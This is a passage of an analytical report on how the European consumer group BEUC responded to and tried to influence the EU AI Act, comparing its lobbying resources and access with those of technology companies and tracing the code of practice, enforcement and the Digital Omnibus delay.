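BEUC called the Act "underwhelming" on 9 December 2023, the day after negotiators reached the deal, in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the new ways to complain and seek collective redress, but objected that the Act did not require independent audits of the models behind systems such as ChatGPT and that its transparency duties were too weak for public scrutiny.

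BEUC was right that the Act requires no independent audit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their most powerful models, but they may do it themselves. However, the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on models, can commission outside evaluations with access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. This power is a real check if the Office has the staff and the will to use it. BEUC responded before the text was final, so it may not have known how far the power would go.

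BEUC's criticism is better supported on transparency. Most of the documentation goes to authorities and business customers, and the public gets only the summary of training content. The three governments that had opposed binding rules proposed a code that would have required developers to publish the results of bias studies, which the Act does not, although the code would have carried weaker penalties.

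The AI Act includes BEUC's main demand from July, specific rules for generative AI outside high-risk uses. BEUC's fear that smaller developers would escape the rules only partly came true, since they must also meet the basic duties. The Act does not require the plain-language account of remaining risks that BEUC asked for. It also does not require monitoring of a system's effects on consumers throughout its life, except where this overlaps with the duty to manage systemic risks.

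### The code of practice

Article 56 left much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. BEUC contributed to the drafting from September 2024. In *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), it praised the chairs for their openness and welcomed a requirement to keep a model's documentation for ten years after the model is withdrawn. It still saw significant shortcomings in transparency and the list of systemic risks. It accepted that the code could not go beyond the Act, but argued that the Act left room for much stronger consumer protection.

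Other groups made a similar complaint about the list in an open letter that BEUC did not sign, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The third draft had moved risks to fundamental rights, along with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, into an appendix of risks that providers could choose to consider. Supporters of the change argued that such harms mostly arise in finished products, and that systemic risks had to come from a model's most advanced capabilities. The signatories replied that training and fine-tuning also affect these harms, and that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights.

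The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under the safety chapter, signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but they must assess only four risks in every case: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of these, only manipulation is close to BEUC's usual concerns, though a serious cyberattack could hurt consumers far more than a biased shopping assistant.

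The code also provides some of the outside scrutiny that BEUC had found lacking in the Act. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for their most advanced models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. But the code is voluntary. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

### Enforcement since August 2026

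The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, get access to models and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

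The AI Office also enforces the disclosure rules and the bans for some finished products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these as systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. The Office would therefore oversee a shopping assistant on a very large online marketplace, while national authorities would normally oversee a small shop's assistant that runs on a licensed model.

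BEUC has since opposed a separate proposal to amend the GDPR that would let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent (*EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, 2026).

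## BEUC's access and influence compared with industry's

### Money and staff

Technology companies and their trade associations declared lobbying costs of about €97 million a year in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. By 2023, the year of the trilogues, the total was €113 million for 651 organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). It had reached €151 million by October 2025, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025).

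The industry's lobbying spending in 2021 was 35 to 39 times the last lobbying costs BEUC declared, €2.5 million to €2.75 million for 2019. The years differ, and neither side spent all of this on AI. BEUC's entire income in 2024, €6.8 million, was about 6% of the industry's 2023 lobbying spending, but this comparison is less fair because it sets income against lobbying costs.

The industry also has far more lobbyists than BEUC. It had the equivalent of 699 full-time lobbyists in 2023 and 890 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. BEUC declared the equivalent of 24.75 full-time staff for 2019, and those staff also covered food, energy and medicines.

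Even single companies outspent BEUC. In 2023 Meta declared €8 million, Apple €7 million, Google €5.5 million and Microsoft €5 million, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023). By May 2026 Meta was declaring more than €10 million for lobbying, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). That is more than BEUC spent on all its activities in 2024. The league puts the combined spending of the 23 biggest technology lobbyists at €73 million. It leaves out anyone who declares less than €1 million, so this total does not show a fall from €151 million.

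All these totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for tighter limits on corporate lobbying. The totals are based on companies' own declarations. LobbyControl found the Register full of errors. It dropped 16 of 189 large entries as implausibly high and suspected other companies of declaring too little. Some association fees are also counted twice. Even if the true total for 2023 were half the declared one, it would still be more than twenty times BEUC's 2019 figure.

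The industry's spending did not all support the same position. In September 2022 BSA, a software association that Microsoft founded, circulated a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. The European Digital SME Alliance was closer to BEUC than to Microsoft on this issue. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) reports that the Alliance advised its members not to sign the letter, because sparing the developers of such systems would leave smaller companies with the compliance work.

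A company with more staff can work on more of the text. During the trilogues, Meta sent governments a 134-page table that compared the three institutions' versions side by side and added Meta's own wording for dozens of articles in a fourth column. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argues that only an organisation with many full-time lobbyists could produce such a document. BEUC could also draft amendments, but probably not on that scale while it was also working on bank loans and car emissions.

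### Which meetings the public can see

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the Commission required only Commissioners, their personal advisers and the directors-general who run its departments to publish their meetings with lobbyists. In December 2024 it extended the requirement to all managers, which added about 1,100 officials, according to *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025).

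Previously, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had to report meetings only if they were rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law, or shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups. The duty now covers all MEPs and their assistants (Kergueno, 2026, *Who really has the EU's ear?*). Parliament extended it after Qatargate, the bribery scandal that broke in December 2022. National diplomats in the Council had no such duty under EU rules.

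BEUC publishes its own count of meetings with the Commission, on all subjects:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commissioners | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Directors-general (with deputies in 2022 and 2024) | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Other staff | 208 | 163 | 169 |
| **Total** | **214** | **179** | **178** |

More than nine in ten of these meetings were with other staff, most of whom did not have to publish their meetings at the time. The official record therefore left out most of BEUC's contact with the Commission. It also left out companies' meetings with such staff, so it does not show who had better access to the officials who drafted the Act.

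The *2025 Annual Report* of DOT Europe, a trade association, lists 29 meetings with Commission officials, 31 with Parliament and 22 with governments and the Council. BEUC reported six times as many Commission meetings for 2024. The comparison is rough because DOT Europe works only on internet policy, members such as Google and Amazon also lobby for themselves, and the two organisations may not count meetings in the same way.

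### Meetings on artificial intelligence

Corporate Europe Observatory counted meetings on AI three times during the negotiations:

| Who reported the meetings | Period | Meetings on AI | Industry and trade associations | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEPs | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 56% | 13% |
| MEPs | January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 67% | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, up to the autumn | 97 | 87% | 12% |

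Both counts of MEPs' meetings come from logs that Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's data, copied from the official website. Researchers counted any meeting whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language. This method misses meetings about the Act logged under titles such as "digital policy" and includes meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the Act. Most MEPs were not required to report their meetings, and some who were did so only after Schyns contacted them.

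Judged only by the first of these counts, BEUC looks like one of the best-connected lobbyists on AI. It had 18 meetings with MEPs on the subject, second only to Google with 28 and ahead of Microsoft with 14 and Meta with 10. BEUC's meetings made up about one in seven of all the civil society meetings.

The diaries leave out a good deal, though. DOT Europe, which had nine meetings of its own, also represented Google. Civil society groups mostly met MEPs who were likely to agree with them. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings but only 23% of those with civil society, while the Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings. These shares are for civil society as a whole, and BEUC may have reached more centre-right MEPs than campaign groups did. If it did not, many of its 18 meetings were with MEPs who already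 largely agreed with it.

Industry's lead was much larger at the top of the Commission. Of the 97 meetings there in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. BEUC therefore had at most 12 meetings, while Google alone had ten. BEUC did have some access at this level. According to its 2021 annual report, it hosted a conversation that year about AI and other topics between the heads of several national consumer groups and Commissioner Thierry Breton, who presented the AI Act with Margrethe Vestager.

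Access to national governments is the hardest to measure. Civil society representatives told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council. LobbyControl's *EU Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) found that Germany's ambassadors to the EU held 83% of their lobby meetings with business and 5% with civil society, though these figures cover all subjects, not just AI. Unequal access could help explain the Council's position on the AI Act, which disappointed BEUC, but governments also had their own reasons for it. France, for instance, hoped that Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

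### BEUC and the second von der Leyen Commission

BEUC had 28 meetings with the Commission in the first months of Ursula von der Leyen's second term, which began in December 2024. BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' federation, had 29, and European farmers' representatives had the most, with 34, as Euronews (2025) reported from Transparency International data. BEUC and BusinessEurope therefore had nearly equal access by this measure.

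The two sides did not have equal access. In introducing the new data, Kergueno counted 5,813 meetings by early April 2025, only 16% of them with civil society. BEUC was one of three non-governmental organisations among the 20 most frequent visitors. By spring 2026 the record had grown to 27,523 meetings, and non-governmental organisations' share was still 16%. BusinessEurope's members also lobby for themselves. In the first half of 2025, the big technology companies alone had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*).

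The database also counts a meeting once for every organisation present, so attending a crowded round table counts the same as spending an hour alone with a director-general. BEUC's total of 28 includes meetings on any subject and does not show how many, if any, were about AI.

Parliament is somewhat more balanced. Fourteen of the 20 organisations that MEPs meet most often represent commercial interests, according to Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*.

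### Signs of influence in the AI Act

Kergueno warns that access is not the same as impact on legislation. For example, members of Microsoft's ethics team met Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, in March 2023 and argued for voluntary commitments, but the Act that Parliament later adopted has binding duties for Microsoft's models.

A match between a demand and the final text is better evidence of influence than a meeting, but lawmakers may have wanted the same thing anyway. Of the demands BEUC won, the Act's listing in the Representative Actions Directive is the easiest to credit to its influence, because few other groups had reason to push such a technical point. However, lawmakers had recently opened the Digital Markets Act to collective actions as well, and BEUC called its own role in that change "instrumental". Parliament and the Council may simply have been following that model in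 the AI Act. If so, BEUC's influence came mostly from its work on the earlier law.

Crediting BEUC is much harder where it had many allies. More than a hundred organisations wanted broader bans, and BEUC was one of 118 that signed the statement against the high-risk filter. Parliament's legal service also criticised the filter, so the statement, the legal opinion or both may have helped narrow it in the final text.

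The table compares industry's requests with the adopted Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found these requests in company papers and meeting minutes, mostly from 2023.

| What companies asked for | What the adopted Act contains | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No high-risk status for general-purpose AI as such (Microsoft, OpenAI) | Separate and mostly lighter duties for models | Met |
| No mandatory role for independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers evaluate their own models, but the AI Office can commission outside evaluations | Mostly met |
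| Companies decide whether their own systems are high-risk, without notifying authorities (Microsoft) | Self-assessment, but with registration and no exemption for profiling | Partly met |
| Duties only for the most capable models (Microsoft) | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones | Mostly refused |
| No special tier for advanced models (Google) | Extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Refused |
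| AI disclosure only for images, audio and video (Microsoft) or deepfakes (Google) | Chatbots must also identify themselves as AI | Refused |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | A public summary of training content | Refused |

Companies lost more of these points than their spending would suggest. But they won the first, which probably mattered most to them because full high-risk duties for every general-purpose system would have cost far more than a summary of training data. They may also have asked for more than they expected to get. *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, concluded that Big Tech had largely prevented the necessary requirements for foundation models. That was too strong, given the duties in the final deal a month later. Corporate Europe Observatory has since argued more narrowly, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, that the deal watered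 down most binding obligations and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

The timing gives some support to the claim of industry influence. In March 2023, Parliament's two rapporteurs proposed high-risk status for systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year, and Parliament later chose lighter duties. But centre-right and liberal MEPs had tabled similar amendments in 2022, so the rapporteurs' proposal might have failed even without the extra lobbying. Industry lobbying may well have shaped those amendments too, though they predate the March surge.

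Microsoft also seems to have had early information. It sent governments a paper arguing for covering only the most capable models. The paper was dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a tiered approach. BEUC published its response to leaked proposals on 23 October. A ten-day head start is valuable in a negotiation that closed in December, though BEUC may have known of the plan before commenting publicly.

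People who took part in the process describe Microsoft as unusually effective. An assistant to an MEP told Schyns that the company has an office a hundred metres from Parliament and meets MEPs regularly, so it already knows them when a new law comes up. An anonymous technology expert called it "the best lobbying entity in Brussels". Both were talking to a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and their views don't prove that Microsoft has this influence. Still, a consumer group with a few digital-policy staff would find it hard to match the access the assistant described.

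BEUC has claimed little credit for the Act. In its 2022 annual report, BEUC said it had considerably improved the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, while the AI Act appeared only among ongoing debates. Its 2024 report lists laws that its work helped to bring about, but not the AI Act, although the EU adopted it that year. The deal on the Act dates from December 2023, which may explain the omission, but the list includes a directive against greenwashing that the EU adopted in February 2024, after negotiations that must also have taken place mostly before that year. Lobby groups have an incentive to overstate their successes, so the omission is fairly good evidence that BEUC did not see the Act as one of its own.

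### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2025 BEUC had to defend the AI Act, which it had earlier called underwhelming. On 12 November, a week before the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, BEUC warned that the package would amount to deregulation of privacy and AI rules, according to MLex's *EU 'digital omnibus' plan risks gutting GDPR and AI Act*. On 16 December it wrote to the member states' ambassadors (*Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals*, 2025), urging them to oppose further deregulation, including the plan to "stop the clock" on the AI Act (Agence Europe, *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission's digital simplification package*).

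In February 2026, BEUC argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* that reopening the Act would create legal uncertainty, expose consumers to unnecessary risks and undermine the work of companies that had already prepared to comply.

Companies had been closely involved before the proposal appeared. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while drafting the package, and of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Some imbalance is natural at workshops about how rules work in practice, since companies have to follow them, but nine places gave consumer groups little chance to describe what they learn from the complaints they receive.

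Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in a January 2026 analysis that the package closely followed the demands of large technology companies and their associations. In *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft and several associations to respond. Meta complained in a lobbying paper that the package "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

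Industry had a reasonable case for a delay. The harmonised standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, so a bank, for example, would have had to make its credit-scoring software comply without knowing how authorities would expect it to test for bias, and might have had to redo the work once the standards were ready. Smaller companies would have found that hardest to afford. EUbusiness reported that EuroCommerce, which represents retailers and wholesalers, supported the political agreement on the amendment as long as it brought simplification and clarity. BEUC's point about companies that had prepared on time is a fair reply, but it does not address the missing standards.

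BEUC failed to prevent the delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, which would otherwise have come under the rules in August 2026. Lawmakers also tightened the Act by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of people.

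Lobbying was one of several reasons for this result. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had named the AI Act as a candidate for deregulation in a September 2024 report on EU competitiveness, and Commission President von der Leyen made simplification a priority of her second term. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to change its digital rules. BEUC had nearly as many meetings with the new Commission as BusinessEurope in early 2025, but von der Leyen had already committed to simplification by then. To stop the delay, BEUC would have needed a majority in Parliament or enough governments to block it in the Council, where consumer groups have usually had the least access.
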